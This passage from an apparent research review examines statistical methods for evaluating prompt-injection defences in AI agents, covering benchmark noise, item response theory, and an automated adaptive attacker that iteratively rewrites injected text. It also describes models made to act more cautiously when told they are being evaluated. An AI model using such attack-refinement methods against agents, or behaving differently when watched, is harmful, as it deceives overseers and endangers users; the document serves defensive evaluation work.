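The warnings may still help with inconsistent sums, despite that second result. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculated that with 50 pairs they could reliably detect only effects of about 23 percentage points or more. For five further comparisons with 114 pairs each, the minimum was 17 to 19 points. They write that their null results "cannot be interpreted as equivalence". They also found a ceiling effect in a separate set of 32 tasks. The agent completed 25 of them with or without warnings, so it could improve on at most seven.

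Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, measured how often agents that operate a user's email, calendar and other applications passed on private information that the recipient should not see. The agents were completing ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. They report a minimum detectable effect of 11.7 points with 117 scenarios per agent, and 26.1 points for their smallest subgroup, which had 18 scenarios.

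The reported minimum detectable difference of 11.7 percentage points is probably too low. It matches the formula for comparing one group with a known rate. For two independent groups of 117 cases and a starting leakage rate of 65%, the minimum is 16 to 18 points. Every agent faced the same scenarios, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference, but how much smaller depends on how many scenarios change outcome. The main results exceed even the larger minimum, since the best and worst agents differed by 84 points and the strongest defence lowered leakage by about 25 points.

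In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models say with what they do when users make harmful requests. They also tested whether agents attempt fewer forbidden tool calls when software blocks such calls. The difference was at most 4.5 points for each of the six models. With about 252 runs per group, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points, so they reported no detectable deterrent effect at this sample size but did not rule one out.

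Evaluators can't apply a minimum detectable effect in percentage points to an agent with a different baseline. The figure of 10 to 13 points is based on a rate well away from 0% and 100%. With 252 cases and a baseline ASR of 2%, an evaluator can expect about five successful attacks, which is too few for even a perfect defence to show a statistically significant improvement on the paired test.

### Showing that two systems are equally robust

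A non-significant difference means only that chance could explain the result. To support the claim that two systems are practically the same, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In the usual version at the 5% level, the test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

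Two of Panthi and Abdelfattah's results show why the interval matters. When the simulated shop returned inconsistent sums, the difference in completion was zero, with a 95% interval from −16 to +16 points. On tasks without planted faults, the agents completed 74 of 114 both with and without the monitor, but the interval was only −5.3 to +5.3 points because the outcome differed in just ten pairs. If the researchers had fixed a margin of ten points in advance, they could have claimed equivalence for the tasks without faults but not for the ones with inconsistent sums.

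Near the ceiling, an equivalence margin can be larger than the greatest possible improvement. If an agent has an ASR of 2% and the evaluator picks a margin of five percentage points, a test with about 130 cases per arm will usually show that a useless defence is equivalent to no defence. But a perfect defence would lower the ASR by only two points, so it would also count as equivalent to no defence. A margin of half a point would make the claim meaningful, but the test would then need about 13,400 cases per arm to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

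The measure can also miss differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points during its runs and restored it to test whether each restored run continued like the original. The final result was the same in all 24, but the intermediate steps differed in 9 of the 24 when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers who rely on restored runs to show that those runs match the originals, for instance within a margin fixed in advance, and to check that the comparison could have detected a mismatch.

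### Repeated and related cases

All these calculations assume that the outcomes of different cases are independent, which is rarely true of benchmarks. AgentDojo builds its 629 cases from 97 user tasks, and an agent that ignores one attack during a task may well ignore others during the same task. If outcomes within the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the 629 cases carry about as much information as 300 independent ones.

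Repeated runs cause a similar problem. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each configuration three times and point out that this makes their significance tests too lenient. When they kept only one run of each, 13 of the 16 comparisons that had passed their strictest test remained significant. In their control runs, which used harmless requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden calls in 648 attempts. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its rate of forbidden calls is about 0.5%. But the 648 runs cover only 12 different requests under varying conditions, so for a claim about new requests, the sample size is closer to 12 and the upper limit is about 22%.

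### Results that depend on the order of the tools

Bounite and Iklassov investigated a source of error that standard calculations leave out. They ran seven open-weight agents on ASB's 400 cases of indirect injection, using servers set up so that identical runs always gave identical results. Then they changed only the hash seed, a random number that Python draws when it starts. The seed is unrelated to the agent or the attack, but ASB stores the names of an agent's tools in a form whose order depends on it, so the seed determines how far down the list the agent sees the attacker's tool.

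Using a different seed changed up to 17% of the verdicts for the agent Llama-3.1-8B but moved its ASR by at most five points, because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail. For Gemma-3-27B, two seeds gave the same ASR of 8.2% but different verdicts on 7% of the cases. Bounite and Iklassov confirmed that the order of the tools was responsible. The verdict changed in 1,313 of the 15,331 comparisons where the two seeds put the tools in different orders, and in none of the 5,439 where the order was the same.

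Fixing the order of the tools makes the results repeatable, but the order chosen still affects them. Sorting the tools alphabetically instead of in reverse raised the number of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 118 to 193, an increase of almost 19 points. The names of ASB's attacker tools begin with a capital letter and those of its ordinary tools do not. Computers sort capitals first, so alphabetical order puts the attacker's tool at the top, and some agents favour the first tool they see. The order also affects comparisons between agents: Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart in one order and 12.6 in the other.

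Mistral-Nemo-12B's results also show how related cases can mislead. Its ASR was 6.6 points higher in alphabetical order, and McNemar's test on the individual cases gives a *p*-value of 0.0002. But the cases come from only ten scenarios, and a test that treats each scenario as one unit gives a *p*-value of 0.41, so the increase might not recur in new scenarios.

Many published effects are no larger than the changes that a different random seed can cause. Zhang and colleagues reported 39 effects of three prompt-based defences on ASB, each from a single value without a measure of variation. Bounite and Iklassov found that the median effect was 2.75 points and that 32 of the 39 were no larger than five points. The two groups tested different models, so this does not prove that any particular result was noise.

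Repeating an identical run on a commercial model can also change the verdicts. Such repeats changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, and the effect of the seed could not be separated from this rerun noise.

Defences can also depend on order. Some use a language model as a gatekeeper that reads the evidence about each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. For each of 98 proposed actions, Bounite and Iklassov gave seven such models the same evidence in different orders. Six of them changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh did so on 7%. An evaluator who tests a gatekeeper with only one order may therefore overestimate how well it will work when somebody else chooses the order.

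### A test for effects larger than the noise

Bounite and Iklassov's framework, TARE (Testing Attribution of Reported Effects), includes a strict test of whether such details could explain a defence's apparent effect. The evaluator runs the baseline agent with two seeds and counts the verdicts that differ, then does the same for the defended agent. Each changed verdict can move the ASR by at most one case, so the two shares of changed verdicts add up to the largest shift that changing the seed could cause if every verdict moved in the same direction. The evaluator attributes an effect to the defence only if it exceeds this sum with both seeds.

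ASB's sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the ASR by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with the other. Changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it. The margin is the sum of these changes, 103 out of 400 or 25.8 points, and both reductions fall far short of it.

Across 18 combinations of agent and defence, five effects passed. A warning wrapped around the user's task lowered the ASR of three agents, by as much as 26 points on Mistral-Nemo-12B. Delimiters lowered the ASR of Qwen3.5-9B by about 8 points and raised that of Qwen3-8B by about 19. Because these two effects are in opposite directions, no change of scale can remove the difference between them.

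The test is deliberately conservative because it treats all changed verdicts as moving in the same direction, which rarely happens. A defence that fails the test may therefore still have an effect. On Qwen3-32B, the sandwich defence lowered the ASR by 18.5 and 16.0 points but failed because the margin was 21 points, even though the ASR without the defence varied by only 1.8 points over four seeds.

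### Averaging over many orders

For smaller effects, Bounite and Iklassov recommend shuffling the tools for each case and repeating the whole benchmark with several shuffles. The evaluator compares the average ASR with and without the defence, and publishes the results with the random number, or key, that determines each shuffle so that others can reproduce the runs.

If two shuffles give different verdicts on a share *I* of *N* cases, and the cases vary independently, the standard deviation of an ASR averaged over *K* shuffles is √(*I*/(2*NK*)). For Llama-3.1-8B, *I* is 13.6% and *N* is 400, so the standard deviation is 1.3 points for a single run and about 1.8 points for the difference between two single runs. That much noise could easily hide a three-point effect. Averaging over six shuffles in each arm reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.75 points.

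A randomization test checks whether the difference between defended and undefended runs could be due to chance. There are 924 ways to divide twelve runs into two groups of six. If the defence does nothing, the labels "defended" and "undefended" are arbitrary, and the actual division should usually produce a difference similar to those from the other divisions. The *p*-value is the share of divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

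They checked the method by planting effects of known size. They took twelve runs of the undefended agent, assigned six at random to each arm, and made a random set of cases fail in every run of one arm. They repeated this 2,000 times for each size of effect and compared the randomization test with McNemar's test on one run per arm. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Planted fall in ASR | Found by averaging six runs per arm | Found by McNemar's test on one run per arm |
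|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% |
| 5 points | 100% | 69.2% |

McNemar's test has difficulty detecting a three-point effect because the effect amounts to only 12 cases, while about 54 verdicts change by chance between two shuffles. TARE's strict test never detected a planted effect on this agent, even at ten points. The comparison somewhat favours averaging, which uses six times as many runs. All the trials also reuse the same twelve runs, and Bounite and Iklassov say the percentages only illustrate the methods' power.

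Averaging over shuffles of the tool order also showed that the sandwich defence lowers the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B. A test planned in advance used eight new shuffles, the same ones with and without the defence. The ASR was lower with the defence in all eight, by 4.8 points on average (*p* = 0.016 after correcting for a second comparison). This took 16 runs of 400 cases instead of two. Repetition reduces the noise from tool order but adds no new attacks, so the result holds for ASB's 400 cases and may not carry over to others.

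Even a fall in ASR that passes the strict test does not show that the agent has learned to resist attacks, because the agent may just be calling tools less often. In the four decreases that passed, between 35% and 69% of the attacks that the defence appeared to stop ended without the agent calling any tool. With delimiters, Qwen3.5-9B called a tool in 44% of cases, down from 81% without them, and when it did call one, attacks succeeded about as often as before.

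## Measuring how well each attack separates safer from less safe models

Researchers can detect a small improvement by running more cases or by using attacks that give more information per case. Exam designers look for informative questions using item response theory, a set of statistical methods that uses many test-takers' answers to estimate how able each person is and how informative each question is. At least three research groups applied these methods to language model safety in 2026.

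### Latent safety, difficulty and discrimination

In item response theory, every test-taker has an ability that nobody can observe directly. In a safety test, the test-taker is a language model, the questions (called items) are attacks or harmful requests, and the ability is the model's latent safety, its general tendency to resist them. A common version of the theory, the two-parameter logistic formula, gives the probability *P* that a model with latent safety *θ* resists an attack:

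*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The attack's difficulty, *b*, is the latent safety at which a model resists it half the time, so a more difficult attack is harder to resist. The attack's discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance of resisting rises around that point. If *a* is 1.5, a model one unit above the difficulty resists 82% of the time and a model one unit below it resists 18% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, these figures are 62% and 38%, so the attack's outcome is much weaker evidence of which model is safer.

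Software estimates all these values together from a table that shows which model resisted which item. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. The two 2026 studies that cover several benchmarks do this with a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing any data. Their prior for latent safety is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

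### How much one attack reveals

The information in an attack measures how much its result narrows down a model's latent safety. It depends on how fast the chance of resisting changes with latent safety, and on how much the result varies by luck. The slope of the curve is *aP*(1 − *P*), and the variance of a single result is *P*(1 − *P*). The information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

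*I* = [*aP*(1 − *P*)]² / [*P*(1 − *P*)] = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

The product *P*(1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is one half, so an attack is most informative about a model that resists it half the time. Doubling an attack's discrimination quadruples the information at that point.

Suppose a model has a latent safety of 2 and faces two attacks, each with a discrimination of 1.5. The model resists an attack of difficulty 2 half the time, so that attack provides 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625 units of information. It resists an attack of difficulty −1 98.9% of the time, so that attack provides only 0.0244 units, about 1/23 as much. Information adds up over attacks, and the standard error of the estimated latent safety is one divided by the square root of the total. To reduce the standard error to 0.5, an evaluator needs 8 attacks of difficulty 2 or 164 of difficulty −1.

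### Which attacks reveal an intervention

An evaluator testing a defence wants to know how much it changes an agent's latent safety. Suppose the defence raises latent safety from 0 to 1 and every attack has a discrimination of 1.5. The last column of the table shows the sample size given by the earlier formula for two separate groups of cases, with 80% power.

| Difficulty of the attack | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Drop in percentage points | Cases per arm |
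|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.9 | 1,440 |
| −1 | 18.2% | 4.7% | 13.5 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 35.8 | 27 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 81.8% | 13.5 | 84 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.9 | 1,440 |

The defence multiplies the odds of resisting by about 4.5 in every row, but the drop in ASR is 40 times larger in the middle row than at either end. The drop is small at the ends because the easiest attacks are close to the ceiling and the most difficult ones are close to the floor.

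The drop is largest when the difficulty lies midway between the agent's latent safety before and after the change. At that point, the two slopes are equal, so making the attack slightly easier or harder does not increase the drop. The attack then succeeds more than half the time against the baseline agent and less than half the time against the improved one. Evaluators rarely know in advance how large the improvement will be, so a sensible test uses attacks with a range of difficulties, starting around the level of the baseline agent.

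High discrimination helps only if the difficulty is right. With a discrimination of 3 and a difficulty of 0.5, an attack's success rate would drop by 64 points. At a difficulty of −1, it would drop by only 4.5 points, because the curve has already flattened out. An attack with half the discrimination would drop by 13.5 points at that same difficulty. An attack with a high *a* may therefore not be discriminating in the sense used so far, which is that its success rate changes clearly when the agent improves.

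### Estimates near the ceiling

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter formula to six safety benchmarks, each with responses from 29 to 82 language models. Four consist of harmful or adversarial requests, and language models judge the replies. The other two are multiple-choice tests. One, WMDP, tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, so a correct answer counts as unsafe.

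On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the 1,000 items, but their estimated latent safety still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that the method can separate models with similar plain scores, such as 95.7% and 99.9%.

Most of this separation comes from the change of scale. A model scoring 95.7% gave 43 unsafe answers and one scoring 99.9% gave a single unsafe answer, a difference that any ordinary significance test would detect. Measured in odds, the second model is already about 45 times better. The order of the models hardly changed. On all six benchmarks, the rank correlation between latent safety and the plain score was at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used data from the same public leaderboard and judged Anthropic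 Red Team too saturated to analyse item by item.

For models that resist nearly every attack, the estimates depend heavily on the prior. Suppose a model resists all of 100 attacks, each with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. This result becomes more likely as latent safety increases, so without a prior the estimate would be infinite. With the prior described above, it is about 2.7. If the prior's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the same responses would give an estimate of about 3.4. One successful attack would lower the first estimate from 2.7 to 2.4, a change smaller than its standard error of 0.45.

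A model's estimated robustness also depends on which attacks succeeded, because the two-parameter formula weights each response by the attack's discrimination. A failure on a highly discriminating attack lowers the estimate more than a failure on a less discriminating one, so the ranking of the safest models can depend on the fitted discrimination of a few attacks. Like any change of scale, the method cannot distinguish two versions of an agent that both resist every attack.

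### How stable the fitted discriminations are

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how far researchers can trust the fitted discriminations. They collected responses from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks cover compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, and truthfulness.

They split the models at random into two halves and fitted the formula to each half separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept 28% of it in the second half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar set. The rest had come from luck in the first half. When there are few models, some items happen to divide them perfectly, with all the safer models resisting and all the others failing. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimate of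 *a* grows without limit.

Rivera and colleagues reduced the problem with priors that make extreme values of discrimination and difficulty less likely. The share of the best items' apparent discrimination that remained in the second half of the models rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. The rest disappeared even though the researchers had far more models than most studies of agents, which often test about a dozen. An evaluator who picks attacks by their fitted discrimination will overestimate how well they work, as will one who picks them by past success.

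### Choosing items during the test

Once researchers know each item's difficulty and discrimination, they can choose items while the test is running. In adaptive testing, the software starts by assuming that the model's latent safety is average and picks the item most informative at that level. It updates its estimate after each response and picks again. The items never change, whereas in an adaptive attack the attacker rewrites the text in response to the system's behaviour.

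Spagliardi and colleagues checked how many items adaptive testing needs to reproduce a full benchmark's ranking of models. They held out ten models, fitted the items on the others, and repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows the number of items at which the average rank correlation first reached 0.90, and the correlation from the same number of randomly chosen items.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items needed with adaptive testing | Correlation from as many random items |
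|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

The headline saving of 99.9% comes from AIR-Bench. Much of that saving is possible because the benchmark is repetitive, as even 38 random items gave a correlation of 0.93. On HarmBench, choosing items at random did as well as adaptive testing, and on SafetyBench it did better.

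A fixed set of items, the same for every model, worked almost as well if the researchers built it one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduced the remaining uncertainty across all models. Choosing the items with the highest total information worked badly. On Anthropic Red Team, 51 items chosen that way gave a correlation of 0.68, worse than random choice, probably because many of them provided the same information about the same models. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem with software engineering tasks, where maximising information alone tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar.

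Similarly, Rivera and colleagues estimated the full scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error when they used about ten adaptively chosen items instead of ten random ones. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 items, and with 50 items random choice was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

Adaptive testing makes it harder to evaluate a defence. As the defended agent resists more attacks, the software gives it harder ones, so the defended and undefended versions face different cases and the evaluator can't use a paired test such as McNemar's. Both versions may even end up with an ASR near 50%. The comparison then depends entirely on the fitted difficulties of the attacks, and on the assumption that these are the same for both versions. A fixed set of attacks avoids this problem, but some of its cases provide little information.

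### One scale or several

All these calculations assume that a single number describes how safe a model is. Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating each model's latent safety separately on each benchmark, then checking how many underlying factors were needed to explain the results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were practically unrelated. Models that scored well on HarmBench tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, so a model can raise its score on one by doing worse on the other. They consider at least two factors well established and the third less certain, because their statistical criteria gave conflicting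 results about it.

They also built a fixed 25-item test for each factor. Using these tests instead of random sets of 25 items reduced the error from 0.062 to 0.047 for refusal strictness and from 0.048 to 0.041 for truthfulness, but only from 0.067 to 0.065 for contextual harm.

Even a single benchmark can mix several kinds of safety. Stewart and colleagues fitted formulas to 81 models' responses on 398 HarmBench items, then predicted responses they had held back. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% gives 0.69. The two-parameter formula scored 0.470 with one latent ability and 0.258 with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests for copyrighted material.

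This exaggerates the case against a single ability. When Stewart and colleagues kept one ability but added a minimum chance of passing to each item, the score improved to 0.322. Rivera and colleagues found that HarmBench was the only one of their eight benchmarks where such a minimum improved the fit, and they suspect lenient judging is the reason. Still, with either formula, three abilities predicted the responses better than one. Spagliardi and colleagues report that their one-ability fit reproduced how often models passed each HarmBench item. This is a weak test, because a formula with a separate difficulty for each item can match those averages even if it is wrong about which models pass.

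### From chat models to agents

All three studies used chat or question benchmarks in which a model gives one reply to one request. An agent faces a different task when it reads a planted instruction while doing a job for its user. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still follow an instruction on a web page to forward an email.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares up to 22 systems on resistance to jailbreaks and on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks. It reports a correlation of 0.72 between the two after adjusting for general knowledge. The interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true link could be weak or almost perfect. Even a strong correlation would be little evidence of how well agents resist indirect prompt injection, because the harmful requests in AgentHarm come from the user rather than from content the agent reads.

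Researchers fit item response formulas to agents mostly to measure their skill. *CWE-bench* (2026) reports a fit for 11 current agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 250 security tasks. It uses the Rasch model, a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination. The fit predicts that the strongest agent would solve each of 66 tasks less than half the time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends tasks of middling difficulty because, as noted above, *P*(1 − *P*) is largest there. These fits show that the method can be applied to agents, but *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that an agent's estimated ability may partly reflect its tools and surrounding software, and a task's estimated difficulty may partly reflect noise or strict grading.

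No one seems to have published a fit of this kind for a large set of attacks on tool-using agents. The best available evidence on whether a single scale would work comes from studies that ran the same attacks on several models.

Some of the evidence is encouraging because it roughly fits a single scale, on which an attack strong enough to beat the safest model should also beat weaker ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model in a public competition and reran them on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) reports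 a similar pattern for web agents, where attacks that beat GPT-5 also beat other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1.

The pattern has exceptions. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, at least half succeeded, but the success rate on at least one weaker model was only 44%. If robustness fell on a single scale, a weaker model should not resist more attacks than a stronger one. Selection may explain this case, since the attacks were chosen because they had worked on Opus once. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks seem to transfer better than they do.

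Other evidence goes against a single scale of robustness. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* describes an experiment that put identical attack text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the agent reads before choosing which tools to use. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 8.8% of cases through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, which model was more robust depended on where the text was placed.

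The two-parameter formula doesn't allow such reversals. If every attack has positive discrimination, the safer of two models is more likely to resist each attack, so no choice of attacks can reverse their true order. Some of the 35 reversals may be chance differences between similar models, but the one between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 is far too large to be chance. An evaluator would need at least two scales, one for each location. But the problem is concentrated in a few models. For the median model, the ASR at the worse location was only 1.4 points higher than the ASR through tool outputs.

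The difficulty of an attack is also hard to guess from its design. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) checks a simulator's assumption that attack success follows a logistic curve over six levels of attack. Tests on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, clearly contradicted the assumption, and the most successful attacks were at level 2. The tests covered only one model and one type of task, with 24 samples for each level, with and without a guardrail. The result is evidence against ranking attacks by how sophisticated they look, but not against item response theory, which estimates difficulty from results.

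### Whether a defence moves an agent along the scale

An attack that separates models well is not necessarily sensitive to a particular defence. Its fitted discrimination comes from differences between models, which vary in size, training and developer all at once, and a defence such as a tool filter changes none of these.

An attack that every undefended model falls for can't separate the models, so researchers usually remove it before fitting. Rivera and colleagues removed all items on which the models did not differ, and Spagliardi and colleagues did nearly the same when they built their fixed sets. Yet a filter that takes away the tool such an attack depends on would cut its success rate from 100% to zero. The formula would predict almost no change for an attack this hard to resist, because it treats a defence as making the agent slightly safer against every attack.

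Rivera and colleagues came close to testing this assumption in an experiment on detecting models that behave differently when they are being tested. They ran 196 HarmBench items on models whose system prompt said that an evaluation was under way and asked for maximum caution. When the instruction applied to every request, estimated latent safety rose by a median of 1.69 units. Comparing a 40-item test with the model's earlier estimate detected the change in 84% of these runs.

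A person-fit statistic measures how unusual a model's pattern of responses is for its estimated latent safety. A model that fails easy items but passes difficult ones gets a poor score. With a cut-off that flagged 10% of unaltered models, the statistic flagged 35% of the runs with general caution, so most of these models looked like ordinary, safer models. When the prompt asked for caution only in the model's weakest category of harm, latent safety rose by a few tenths of a unit and the statistic flagged 90% of the runs. When only a trigger phrase activated the caution, the statistic flagged 97%.

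Many defences for agents are selective in the same way. In the experiment with the two locations, repeating the user's instruction or marking off untrusted text greatly reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs, but attacks through tool descriptions still succeeded much more often. Suppose such a defence raises an agent's latent safety from 0 to 1 against attacks through outputs and does nothing against attacks through descriptions. If the attacks have difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1.5, an evaluator who uses only attacks through outputs will measure a 36-point drop in success rate, one who uses only attacks through descriptions will measure no drop, and one who uses equal numbers of each will measure an 18-point drop. All three could have chosen attacks that are highly informative about the undefended agent.

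Psychologists check for this problem by looking for differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder for one group than for another even among test-takers of equal ability. Stewart and colleagues looked for it on HarmBench by comparing 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared pass rates on each item within each band. A few items differed, but most of the differences disappeared when they matched the models by ability on the relevant kind of request instead of by overall ability.

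An evaluator could use the same check, with undefended and defended agents as the two groups, to find attacks that a defence makes unusually easy or hard to resist. This would require many agents, each tested with and without the defence. Stewart and colleagues doubt that even 21 and 11 models are enough for the more elaborate versions of the check.

Fitted difficulties also depend on which systems went into the fit. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that all the parameters may change when the test-takers or the items do, and Spagliardi and colleagues say that theirs apply only to the models they tested. For a developer tracking one agent, past versions of that agent are a closer match than a mixed pool of other companies' models. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) takes this approach with ordinary tasks, fitting the Rasch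 model to earlier runs of an agent that its developers keep changing. It then sorts the questions into bands by difficulty and picks the middle question from each band. To do the same with attacks, a developer would need past versions that differed in how well they resisted, including some with defences similar to the new version's. If every past version resisted nearly every attack, the results would provide very little information about which attacks are harder to resist.

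## Experiments that compare fixed attacks with adaptive ones

When a set of attacks rarely succeeds, an evaluator can try stronger ones. Most of the attacks described so far are fixed, meaning the text was written before the test and used unchanged on every system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to how the defended system behaves.

Adaptation can raise a defended agent's measured ASR for two reasons. The new text may be a better attack in general, which would also succeed more often against the baseline agent. In that case, adaptation moves the baseline off the ceiling and gives the defence something to prevent. Or the new text may exploit a weakness of one defence and do no better against the baseline agent, in which case the fixed attack made the defence look stronger than it is. An evaluator can't tell which happened from the defended agent's ASR alone.

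### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers first learned to distrust fixed attacks from work on image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many groups published defences against this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*, showed that defences that did well against fixed attacks failed against attacks adapted to how the defences worked. Developers of new defences then began to run adaptive attacks themselves, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses*, broke thirteen defences that had passed such tests. Ma and colleagues, who recount this history, conclude that one score against one fixed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The thirteen defences also show that an adaptive test can be too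 weak, especially when the defence's developers run it.

Attacks on language models are harder to automate than attacks on image classifiers. A program can calculate how each small change to a picture affects the classifier's output, and this works better than anything a person could devise. Words can't change by tiny amounts, and a slightly different wording may have a large and unpredictable effect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GCG, a well-known method that uses the model's internal calculations to find a string of 20 tokens (pieces of words). GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, yet expert humans still routinely do better than automated methods. Adaptive attacks on agents therefore vary greatly in strength.

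### How AutoDojo adapts an attack

AutoDojo adds an automated attacker to AgentDojo and to AgentDyn, a similar benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The attacker can write text in one or more places that the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill, and can try repeatedly. It sees only how often the planted instruction works, not the model's internals or its reasoning. It knows which types of defence exist but not which one the agent uses. Ma and colleagues consider this realistic, since a criminal who diverts payments can count the payments that arrive.

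The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask for either, so the search looks for one text that works across all the user tasks in which the agent reads the same content. A candidate's score is the number of those tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Counting across tasks also helps the search, because a text may succeed once by chance.

AutoDojo starts by scoring existing attacks against the defended agent. In each round, it gives the five best attacks so far, with their scores, to a language model called the optimiser (Gemini 3.1 Pro by default). The optimiser suggests why some attacks worked and others failed, and what type of defence might be active. It then writes one new attack by revising a good one, combining two, or switching to another style. AutoDojo tests the new attack on the agent and records its score. After six rounds, it returns the best of the new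 attacks.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models in three of AgentDojo's environments, with 389 attack cases. They used AgentDojo's standard attack as the fixed attack for comparison. They left out the workspace environment because, in a first trial, the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases. Narisetty and colleagues had seen no attack succeed in that environment.

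### A baseline that stays near the ceiling

Adaptation did not reliably make the attack stronger against agents without a defence:

| Model without a defence | ASR with the fixed attack | ASR with the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% |

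Every defence looked effective on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the baseline attack success rate was near zero. The adaptive attack succeeded against this model in seven of the 389 cases instead of one. That is a large relative increase, but the agent is still very close to the ceiling. Even a perfect defence can give a significant result in McNemar's test only if the attack succeeds at least six times without it.

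The adaptive attack succeeded in one to seven cases against each of the ten defences. Progent and CaMeL did well, allowing two successes each. But even if both successes were among the original seven, the defence would have stopped only five attacks, which is not significant (*p* = 0.0625). Only ROPE, which allowed a single success, could have shown a significant effect. Although the attack was adaptive, these results are of almost no help in choosing a defence for Claude Haiku 4.5.

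A fixed attack can detect harm from a defence even when the baseline is too close to the ceiling to measure an improvement. One example on this model is ProtectAI, a small classifier that examines each sentence of a tool's output and deletes those it flags as malicious. With ProtectAI, the number of successful attacks rose from one to eleven, ten of them in the Slack environment. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value below 0.01 whether or not the attack that succeeded without ProtectAI is among the eleven, although the Slack cases share only 21 user tasks and so are not independent. Perhaps the classifier deleted the sentences that would have made the model suspicious and left the rest of the instruction in place.

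Six rounds of search with one optimiser found few adaptive attacks that worked against Claude Haiku 4.5, which isn't enough to show that the model resists all such attacks.

### Defences that failed once the attack changed

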